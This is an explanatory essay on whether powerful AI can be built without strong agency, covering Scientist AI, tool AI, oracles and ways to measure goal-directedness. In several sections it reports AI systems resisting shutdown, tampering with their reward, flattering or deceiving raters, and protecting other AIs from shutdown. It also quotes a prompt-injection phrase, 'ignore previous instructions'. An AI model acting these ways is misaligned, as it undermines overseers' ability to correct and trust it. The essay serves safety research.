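# Can a powerful AI be built without strong agency, and is it worth trying at modest odds?

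## What would it mean for a powerful AI to lack strong agency?

Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions and has no preference about what its answers cause. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which plan and act with little supervision across many kinds of task. A minority of researchers regard that as a dangerous default. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called for non-agentic designs in 2017, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has done so since 2023. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed version, a predictor named Scientist AI. No developer is known to have trained such a system at the scale of today's leading models, so much of the debate relies on conceptual arguments and on evidence from systems that only resemble it.

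### Agents, goals and degrees of agency

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals, which are outcomes it favours over the alternatives. Its policy is its strategy for pursuing those goals, in practice a rule for choosing what to do next based on what it has observed. Developers often produce policies by reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward.

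Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has intelligence comparable to a person's, while superintelligence exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Neither definition requires an AI to have goals, and the proposal for non-agentic AI depends on this.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions a system can take, and so the outcomes it can bring about. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system produces its outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

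Their extreme example of lacking affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. Such a person may be highly intelligent and want many things but, as the authors describe the case, cannot act on the world at all. In reality, many patients can move their eyes, and some have dictated whole books that way. One narrow channel to an attentive listener is therefore a considerable affordance, and a system that only answers questions has such a channel. The authors concede that even software its operators have sealed inside a test environment can still act through those operators.

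They hold that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one of the three would deal with most of the risk of losing control. A powerful AI has to keep its intelligence. Its affordances can be reduced but not eliminated, because its answers are useful only if someone reads them. Weakening its agency therefore mostly means reducing its goal-directedness.

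The paper describes that idea in terms of symmetry, in which a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its surroundings to another, all else being equal. Suppose developers score a rain-forecasting program by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened (the log-likelihood, a standard training target). If it rains on a fifth of days like today, the program scores best in the long run by answering 20 per cent. The target favours neither rain nor sunshine. If the developers count rainy days double, the best answer for the same day rises to 33 per cent, even though rain is no more likely. By the paper's standard, the evenly scored program has no goal, while the unevenly scored one has a preference. It is debatable whether so slight a lean deserves the same word as a drive to win at chess, but the example shows that a small change in scoring can break the symmetry.

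### Predicting an agent without being one

A system without goals can still predict how agents with goals will behave, just as a criminologist can forecast where a burglar will strike next without wanting to burgle anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on the difference between honestly predicting what agents will do and making predictions in order to bring something about. An honest predictor, in this sense, may forecast lies, plots and even the effects of publishing its own forecast, but it must not choose the forecast for the sake of those effects. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic program might propose to deploy a software patch, and the predictor would estimate what would probably follow.

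Influence alone is not a sign of agency. A published election forecast may change how people vote. If the forecaster would have given the same number regardless of its effect, the influence was incidental. But if the forecaster picked one of several defensible numbers because it helped a candidate, that choice was an action in pursuit of a goal, even though the published page might look identical.

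### Five systems

A weather model and a protein-structure predictor are at the non-agentic end for the same reason as the evenly scored rain program. The weather model takes in the present state of the atmosphere and returns a later one. The protein predictor takes in the sequence of building blocks in a protein and returns the shape it folds into. Developers train both to match measurements. People evacuate coasts and design drugs based on the results, but training never favoured a prediction because of what people did in response. Both systems offer only limited reassurance because they are narrow. Neither has a model of human beings, which a general predictor would need.

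Bengio and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. This applies both to an engine that searches through sequences of moves and to a neural network that proposes a move at once, where the planning is implicit in what the network has learned. But the engine's affordances and knowledge are limited to chess, so its agency is weak despite its superhuman skill and definite goal.

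A language model trained only to predict text is hard to classify. Under the definition of agency that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2025, such a model is not goal-directed, since matching the distribution of human writing favours no outcome. But in discussing risk, they pointed out that the model imitates humans, who do have goals. It may infer from a prompt what sort of person is writing, then produce the words that person would use to pursue an aim nobody mentioned. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing the imitation of human drives as a plausible source of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. The two judgements are roughly compatible, because training that favours no outcome can still produce a model whose text serves a goal. Training only to predict therefore does not guarantee a system without goal-directed behaviour, and developers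 deliberately give most commercial models goals through further training, often by reinforcement learning.

A text-only model becomes part of an agent when it runs in a loop with tools. A scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model, writes a goal into the prompt, carries out whatever command the model produces, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. Each output is still a guess at what a person with that goal would write, but the whole system observes, acts and keeps pursuing an outcome. Its affordances are whatever the code can reach. The model's weights are unchanged, so the agency belongs to the whole system, and critics stress how little code this takes.

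### How researchers try to measure goal-directedness

These verdicts depend heavily on knowing how each system came to be. A test for agency would help with a large neural network whose workings its makers cannot read, but it is hard to devise one because anyone can describe any behaviour as the perfect pursuit of some goal, if only the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, observe that broad formal definitions can count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents, and they doubt that the concept should guide AI research at all.

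Biehl and Virgo's definition of agency, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), is permissive. It depends on whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about the hidden facts of a decision problem (a POMDP). Even a machine with no outputs can then have "actions", though they exist only in the interpretation. A locked-in person with no channel to the outside world might well count as an agent under this definition, but would have no agency on Bengio's account.

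*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. It slips the wrong way 25 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so heading right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and heading left 30 per cent. If the cheese were on the right only 10 per cent of the time and the mouse learned of the change, a mouse that is after cheese would start heading left, and that switch is the evidence that it has a goal.

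A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would carry on as before if the heater were altered to cool the room. A network trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent either once it has stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues stress that both count as agents if one includes the process that created them, since the engineers would have designed a different thermostat and the training would have produced a different network.

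A frozen predictor almost trivially counts as a non-agent, so a more informative test is whether training would have produced different answers if those answers had had different effects. Bengio's group aims to ensure that it would not, through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers. A language model run in a loop may count as an agent even when frozen, because its plan may change when a researcher states in the prompt that a tool now works differently.

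*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) turns the counterfactual idea into a three-part definition of agency. One condition is that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. A weather model presumably fails this condition because it doesn't represent its forecasts as actions. A general predictor would meet it, since much of what people want from one is forecasts of what actions will lead to. Any argument that it is non-agentic would have to rest on something else.

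*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible, than by guessing blindly. For a single choice among n options, the score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best such model gives to the choices actually made, plus log n. With two options, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, and one that always heads for it scores the maximum, 0.69.

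Random behaviour scores zero on this measure, and so does even skilled behaviour with respect to an outcome the system cannot affect. A weather model therefore scores zero with respect to tomorrow's rainfall, because its forecasts don't change the weather. It could in principle score above zero with respect to evacuations, but someone would have to check. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure, so a system that aims at something else can look aimless. The measure is close to useless for a language model's own text, since any deterministic system looks maximally directed at its own outputs.

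*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. The score is the model's gain over random performance divided by the gain that full use of its abilities would bring, so 1 means full effort and 0 means no better than chance. Eight models stacked simulated blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and urging them to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap.

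Those models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have long since replaced them. A more lasting limit is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that neglected that goal to pursue one of its own would score as less goal-directed, which is roughly the opposite of what a safety researcher would want the score to show.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is goal-directed, and that one must also examine its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the model's representation of each maze from its internal activity. The reconstructions were coarse, with about 70 per cent of squares correct. On average,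 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one, as one would expect if the model were pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map.

In mazes with a key but no door to unlock, the model also picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that this happened because the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This is a small, harmless example of behaviour that looks like it serves an aim nobody assigned.

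They draw no line below which a system would count as non-agentic, and it is hard to see how their method could supply one. Finding an internal map is little evidence of agency, because a pure predictor needs a map too. Their attempts to change the model's behaviour by editing single layers also failed, so it is unclear whether the information they can read from the model drives its moves. None of these methods can certify that a system has no goals, because each tests only for a particular goal or a response to a particular change. A system could pass and still have goals that nobody thought to test for. This is partly why proponents of non-agentic AI have to rely on arguments about training.

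### Why goals worry people, and what the dispute is about

Even a harmless goal can be a problem in a very capable system, because some subgoals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with almost any other goal. These are called instrumental goals. A system with an innocuous task has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. If it is weaker than its overseers, it also has a reason to hide this. Bengio and colleagues add that forbidding the bad subgoals is hard, because any written safety rule leaves loopholes and a better planner finds more of them. Researchers have seen such behaviour in tests designed to elicit it, but how strongly the argument applies to the goals of real systems is contested. A chess engine would win more games if nobody could unplug it, but it knows only about chess and has no concept of being unplugged. The worry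 is about systems that combine goals with broad knowledge of the world and the means to act on it.

Removing an AI's goals would remove the reason for all this, if the AI could still be capable enough to be useful. People who disagree about whether this is possible often have different questions in mind, and four need separate answers.

1. Can such a system be capable enough? Some critics hold that hard intellectual work, research above all, requires the pursuit of goals, so that a pure predictor would stay too weak to matter.
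2. Would it stay free of goals? Training might produce them unasked, and users might supply them with a scaffold.
3. Would it be used in time? A safe predictor that arrives after others have deployed dangerous agents, or that nobody adopts, protects no one.
4. Is the attempt worth its cost? Money and talent spent here are not available for other safety work, and progress on predictors might also help people who build agents.

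The proposal needs a favourable answer to each of the first three questions, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were answered favourably, gives all three together a one in eight chance. The fourth question is instead whether odds like that can justify the attempt, and someone who thinks the proposal will probably fail can still answer yes.

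## Which non-agentic designs were proposed before Scientist AI?

Long before Bengio's group described Scientist AI in 2025, researchers had suggested ways to get useful work from a powerful AI without letting it act on the world. Most of these designs kept a system that searches for the best plan or the highest reward, but limited what it could do with the result. Two proposals from 2023 started instead with a model that learns only to describe the world, and Scientist AI was developed from one of them.

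### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that AGI could work much like Google Maps. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make AGI safe by giving it carefully designed goals. He thought that releasing an agent built this way had more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design.

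A tool AI would recommend actions and leave the decision to the user, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. It would take in a fixed body of data and a quantity to maximise, such as a farm's yield, and calculate which action would raise that quantity most. It would then show the user the action, its likely intermediate effects and some high-scoring alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. The power comes from the planning in both cases, so a tool would in theory give up little except the ability to act unsupervised.

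Karnofsky's main evidence was that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software. He suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could also build an AGI that leaves out the final step of acting. He acknowledged that this might not be possible for some routes to AGI, such as emulating a human mind as a black box.

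A tool AI is still goal-directed to some degree, because it chooses a plan based on the outcome the plan would bring about. It does not choose the plan based on the effects of displaying it, so he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. But a plan can do harm without trickery if the quantity to maximise leaves out something people care about. The best-scoring plan may sacrifice that thing, and the user's only protection is noticing this in the summary.

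The most obvious loss of capability is in gathering information. An agent can seek out the information it needs, while a tool has to work with the data it has, perhaps with a few pre-approved actions such as querying a search service, and recommend that someone collect more if that would help. Karnofsky answered that programmers could remove human review one step at a time, as each step proved reliable. He also thought a tool could help with self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. To the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway, he replied that such people would be unlikely to slow down to apply anyone's safety theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

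*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* recounts two replies to the idea of tool AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered that tool AI was neither trivial nor obviously how AGI would develop. The essayist Gwern answered that tools would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents.

Four years later, Karnofsky had become less hopeful about his own idea. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring the Institute's warnings, probably including the difference between tools and agents. But he found that no established field had the relevant expertise. He added in the longer account behind that post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that he had not seen any AI researchers make his argument.

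His technical reasons had also changed. He thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, and he had been counting on that transparency. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. Both worries have held up, since the leading developers now mostly build agents from networks they can only partly interpret.

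### Oracles

An oracle answers questions and has no other way to act. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Karnofsky complained that the paper treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool had no motives to contain.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) asked how to get honest answers from an oracle under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They modelled the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that gets its highest possible reward by escaping. They also supposed that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead its users to release it, so an ordinary oracle would choose that answer.

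One earlier design is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which case no person ever sees the answer. An automated system then waits for the actual outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.

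Suppose the question is about some number F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers o. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that pays best on average for the honest expectation of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is an example. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is already settled at zero by the time anyone reads it. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the point in terms of cause and effect: the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the incentive to influence it disappears.

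Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. They changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5 for this company, because the profit would then be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero in erasures, when the public did not see the forecast, but not when the public saw it.

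Whether that error matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to stop it from coming true. A health ministry could use an estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill if nobody received a warning. But an investor who wants to know a share's price after the forecast appears would instead get the price it would have had without the forecast.

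The design gives up a lot of capability in exchange for this protection. The oracle learns only from erasures, which are meant to be rare. Its users can ask only about things that an automated system can later measure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for instance, they would have to make sure that someone tests the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might foresee this and describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The protection also fails if the oracle can manipulate the automated judge. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

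Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. It can handle a wider range of questions because people read its answers and the reward depends on what happens next. For example, a foundation choosing a research project could fund the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. However, the oracle can convey little information. If operators trust only five-bit messages, they can offer 32 possible answers. Two oracles giving five bits each could distinguish 1,024, but the two halves might be harmless separately and dangerous together, so the operators would have to verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, which often can't be done.

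These oracles are non-agentic only in a loose sense, because both designs assume the underlying system is goal-directed. The low-bandwidth version has fewer ways to act, and the counterfactual version's reward cannot depend on what its readers do.

### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone would need a single general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Each service returns a product, and people or other services decide what to do with it. A city that wanted a new bridge might get designs from several competing services, have others estimate the costs and look for weaknesses, and leave the choice to its officials.

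Drexler expected the power to come from the range of services and from automating research. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could improve quickly and eventually cover every task a superintelligent agent could do. No single system would have to rewrite itself or hold a long-term plan for the world. This limits the scope of goals but does not remove them, because a service may well pursue an outcome within its own task.

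Drexler therefore conceded less about capability than the others did. His concession was about control. He accepted that people could still build a general agent, and that advanced services would help them do it, but argued that the services would reduce the incentive to try. That depends largely on how much time and money it takes to keep people involved in the decisions between services, which a single agent would make for itself. In 2023 he judged that his general picture of AI development fitted the era of large language models quite well, although he had not anticipated the technology.

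### Models that only predict

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, sets out another approach, in which the user gets useful work from a language model by choosing what it predicts. The paper treats the model as a general predictor of what someone would observe under circumstances described in the prompt. For example, the prompt might describe a research article by a respected scientist who has had several more years to work on a problem. The model predicts the article's text, and the user reads it and decides what to do with it. The approach's power comes from the people whose work the model predicts, and from the option of placing them in circumstances that never occurred.

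This puts a soft limit on capability. The more advanced the result a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI would have written it in the circumstances described, and the model may then predict the output of a dangerous AI, including any deception it contains. Hubinger and colleagues suggested describing circumstances in which people rather than AIs did the work. They recommended the method for human-level and slightly superhuman abilities, but did not claim it would work far beyond that. Two of them, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, later studied how to reward forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict.

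Yoshua Bengio proposed the direct ancestor of Scientist AI in a post titled "AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?", published on 7 May 2023. His AI scientist would take in observations, form many theories that might explain them, and weight each theory by its probability. It would answer questions with probabilities that reflect all the theories. People would decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Because the system would try to work out what is true rather than predict what people would write, human knowledge would not limit it as it limits a text predictor. Bengio expected large neural networks to make the necessary calculations manageable. He pointed to work on generative flow networks, which learn to propose explanations in proportion to their probability.

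The AI scientist would not carry out its own ideas, so its pace would depend partly on people. Bengio also recognised that others could turn such a system into one that acts, and he called for a ban on powerful "executive" AI unless its makers could prove it safe. One objection, in a detailed early reply, was that a harmless scientist could still serve people with poor ethics, and that human ethics was already failing to keep up with technology. On this view, AI would have to become superhuman at ethics as well as science, at which point it might as well act for itself. That conclusion assumes that someone can verify an AI's ethics, which is close to the problem Bengio was trying to avoid. The point about misuse is harder to answer, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues left deliberate misuse out of their safety argument.

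### What the later design took over

In the same 2026 paper, they described earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They took inspiration from one containment method, the "counterfactual disconnection" of Babcock and colleagues (2017), but their central idea was to train the AI inside the box so that it would be highly unlikely to develop preferences.

A counterfactual oracle's reward depends on a later event in the world, so it could gain by corrupting the system that measures that event. Consequence-invariant training removes that opportunity because the score depends only on a fixed body of data and the probabilities the designers assume at the start.

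Karnofsky separated calculating from acting, in that his tool would search for the action that scored best but not carry it out. Bengio and colleagues make the separation stricter by moving the search into scaffold code that people can inspect, so that the model only estimates what would probably follow from each option. They also accept that people may use the predictor as part of an agentic system, provided that its own estimates of harm determine which actions go ahead. This is more permissive than Bengio's 2023 call for a ban.

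Scientist AI depends much more on training than Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle does. They designed their safeguards to work even if the oracle had goals and wanted to escape. The main argument for Scientist AI's safety would fail if training gave it goals.

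## How is Scientist AI, the most developed proposal, supposed to work?

Bengio proposed Scientist AI because he thinks both main stages of training today's language models give them goals nobody chose. He would keep the large neural networks and most of the raw data, but change how the data are presented to the network and what the training aims at.

### Where the unwanted goals come from

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, and it may pick up their goals too. Bengio points out in the September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that one such goal is self-preservation, because people write a lot about survival and controlling their own lives.

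In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and giving answers that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague target because a model can earn it by flattering the raters, deceiving them or withholding information from them. Flattery is the most familiar result, since text that agrees with the reader often scores better than text that is true. After training ends, the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded.

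In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues took the argument about reward to its extreme. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. If the AI could write to that memory, it could give itself the highest reward at every moment, much as a full-grown grizzly can take the fish that a trainer once handed it for doing tricks as a cub. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Under fairly mild assumptions, this is the best strategy for a system that pursues long-run reward. But training might instead produce a network that keeps only the habits that earned reward, without pursuing reward itself, and the argument would not apply to it. The paper's evidence for tampering consists of weak attempts in scenarios that researchers had engineered.

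The effects of imitation and reward are also hard to tell apart. Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before the 2026 design paper came out. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio gave imitation so much weight when companies deliberately train models to pursue goals. Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He could not see how this helped them earn reward, whereas protecting one's own kind is very human. Yet his September post gives a reward-based reason for agents to cooperate, since those with overlapping goals gain by communicating. He presents these explanations as hypotheses. The design drops both imitation and reward, so it does not depend on which of the two matters more.

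### Rewriting the data

Even a perfectly calibrated text predictor only estimates whether someone would write "AI will never surpass humans", while its users usually want to know whether the sentence is true. The first step of the 2026 design is meant to separate these two questions before training begins.

A program rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false, and labels each one a "communication act" or a factual statement. Most are communication acts, which record that a particular person or organisation said something, with the place and date. Bengio and colleagues reserve factual statements for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems. When the right label is unclear, the program should choose "communication act".

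This turns a claim that may be false into a true record that someone made it. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though it isn't. The same treatment works for text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. "Torture is wrong" becomes something that a certain person said, so the designers don't have to settle first whether moral claims can be true. Accordingly, they don't promise that the system would arrive at the moral truth.

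The form of the factual statements matters more than their content. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method would not work without some factual statements, because they teach the network a way of stating how the world is rather than what somebody said. Users can then ask questions in that form about politics or psychology, where nearly all the evidence is testimony.

The rewriting might also help against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides commands in text that a model will read. If a web page contains "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives a record that the page contained those words rather than an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the rewriting program or a large share of the data.

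### Learning from claims

A person can claim X whether or not X is true, so whenever the data contain such a claim, the design adds a hidden (or latent) variable, "X is true". Nobody has observed a hidden variable directly, so the system has to infer it. To explain why the person made the claim, the network must assign a probability to X itself. It may also use other hidden variables, such as the speaker's motives or the beliefs of their group.

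Suppose X starts with a probability of 0.3, and two independent sources assert it. Each would do so with probability 0.9 if X were true and 0.2 if it were false. The rules of probability then give

P(X given both claims) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.243 / 0.271 ≈ 0.90.

A single source would have raised the probability only to 0.66. If the second source had copied the first, the probability should still be 0.66, which is one reason to record who said what and when.

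A model that learns to continue text instead estimates how likely people are to assert X. With the same numbers, the chance that a third source asserts X is 0.83. This is close to 0.90, the probability that X is true, so the difference is easy to miss. But suppose the sources belong to a club whose members assert X nine times out of ten whether or not it is true. Their claims then provide no evidence about X, so its probability stays at 0.3. The text model would correctly give a probability of 0.9 that the next member asserts X, and it would usually assert X itself when writing as a member.

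Wiblin objected that current language models mostly reject conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed that this holds when the model is not playing the part of a believer, and that current models probably represent the truth internally to some degree. But he complained that users cannot ask for that representation directly, because they get what some persona would say. He also expected more trouble from mistakes and prejudices that most people share than from fringe beliefs.

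In the example, the reliability of the sources was given, but a real system would have to learn it. It would also have to learn what "X is true" means in fields where nobody supplies the right answers. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best explanations will mostly refer to facts. A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what many people wrote in different languages and contexts, and must also fit the measurements. An explanation based only on how people talk would need a separate account for each context.

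This is plausible where independent evidence exists. It is less plausible where nearly everyone repeats the same mistake and nothing measurable contradicts it, because "X is true" and "people here say X" may then explain the records about equally well. The authors call the idea an assumption that needs testing in any working system. They suggest asking the same question in both forms and checking whether the answers survive paraphrase and translation. Bengio expects that if the method transferred badly to such fields, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. However, it could also misread a question and answer confidently, and the argument that it wouldn't is informal.

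### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

The Predictor is the component that learns all this. It takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y given x), its estimate of how probable y is if x is true. For instance, y might be "the bridge will need repairs within five years" and x a set of inspection results. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on the data. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, each in effect a program that describes how some facts bring about others. Shorter programs get much more prior weight, and every model gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the data. Bengio and colleagues write the prior as P₀ and the dataset of n records as Dₙ, so the target for each question is

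Pₙ(y given x) = P₀(y, x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ).

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the Predictor is from its target. The design requires a loss that is zero only when Q equals the posterior on every question. Nobody can calculate the posterior to compare it with Q, so training finds errors mainly by looking for inconsistencies. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that a drug lowers blood pressure, 0.5 that it prevents strokes if it lowers blood pressure, and 0.4 that it does both. The first two figures imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so at least one of the three is wrong, and training would adjust them until they agree with each other and with the recorded data. As consequence-invariant training requires, the loss ignores what the answers cause. An honest answer, meaning one not chosen for its effects, can still be wrong if the data are thin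 or the prior is bad.

### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network, or it can reason in steps using a second learned component, the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare these to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. The Explainer generates intermediate statements relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages its answer over the possibilities.

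Take the question whether a city's reservoir will run low by September. The Explainer might propose "the spring rains will fail". If the Predictor gives that a probability of 0.4, and gives the reservoir a 0.7 chance of running low if the rains fail and 0.1 if they don't, the answer is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

A realistic question involves many such statements, and even thirty have more than a billion possible combinations of true and false. The system therefore samples a manageable number of combinations and averages the results. The Explainer only selects which statements to consider, so the approach depends on it finding good ones. For a mathematical conjecture, it could propose a proof outline, which might justify much more confidence than a direct guess would.

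Many current language models also write out reasoning before they answer, but a model can write a persuasive argument that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Scientist AI uses the probabilities of its intermediate statements, which users can read, to calculate its answer. If an argument looks plausible but does not support its conclusion, the probabilities should be inconsistent, and training penalises this.

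The authors acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out internally rather than what a person would say. The network could hold information in a form that is never expressed as a sentence, and the Explainer would then leave it out.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold connects the Predictor to its users. It puts each question into the right form, calls the Predictor and decides whether to release the answer.

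Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the same network again to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

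Suppose the probability of the harm is 0.02 if the system releases the answer and 0.001 if it does not. The log-odds are −3.89 and −6.91, so the excess is about 3.0, and a limit of 2 would block the answer. Releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 20, while a limit of 2 allows a factor of at most 7.4.

The rule allows larger increases in the probability of common harms than of rare ones. If an answer raised the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.30, the excess would be 0.54 and the system would still give the answer, even though it adds ten percentage points of risk and the blocked answer would have added less than two. A single limit for every kind of harm would therefore make little sense. Bengio thinks society should choose the limit, and that it should depend on the harm.

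Answers that are acceptable individually can also be dangerous together. If three answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 1.5 and the effects added up, each would stay under a limit of 2, but together they would raise a risk of 0.001 to about 0.08. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, and suggest dividing the total allowed risk among the answers. They leave open how to establish, in a real deployment, that the individual limits add up to the overall one. They also assume that not answering is safe, which may not be true when a doctor asks about a poisoned patient.

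Designers describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio argues this is more realistic than requiring a mathematical formula for harm, as some proposals for provably safe AI do. If a description has several readings, the Predictor should give weight to each, so a dangerous reading raises the estimated probability of harm and makes refusal more likely. Someone still has to choose which harms to guard against, and the authors do not claim to have solved that problem.

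The guardrail can check an untrusted agent's proposed actions in the same way. This is the first use Bengio has in mind, since companies could add the guardrail to the agents they already run.

When a forecast could change what it predicts, the scaffold also looks for an answer that remains correct once people have heard it. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's test, that answer is 10.5 rather than the counterfactual oracle's 6. Sometimes several answers qualify. For example, if voters trusted the system enough, whichever candidate it named as the likely winner might win. The scaffold must then choose by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. If no answer qualifies, it can pick the one that comes closest.

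### Why the answers should be accurate

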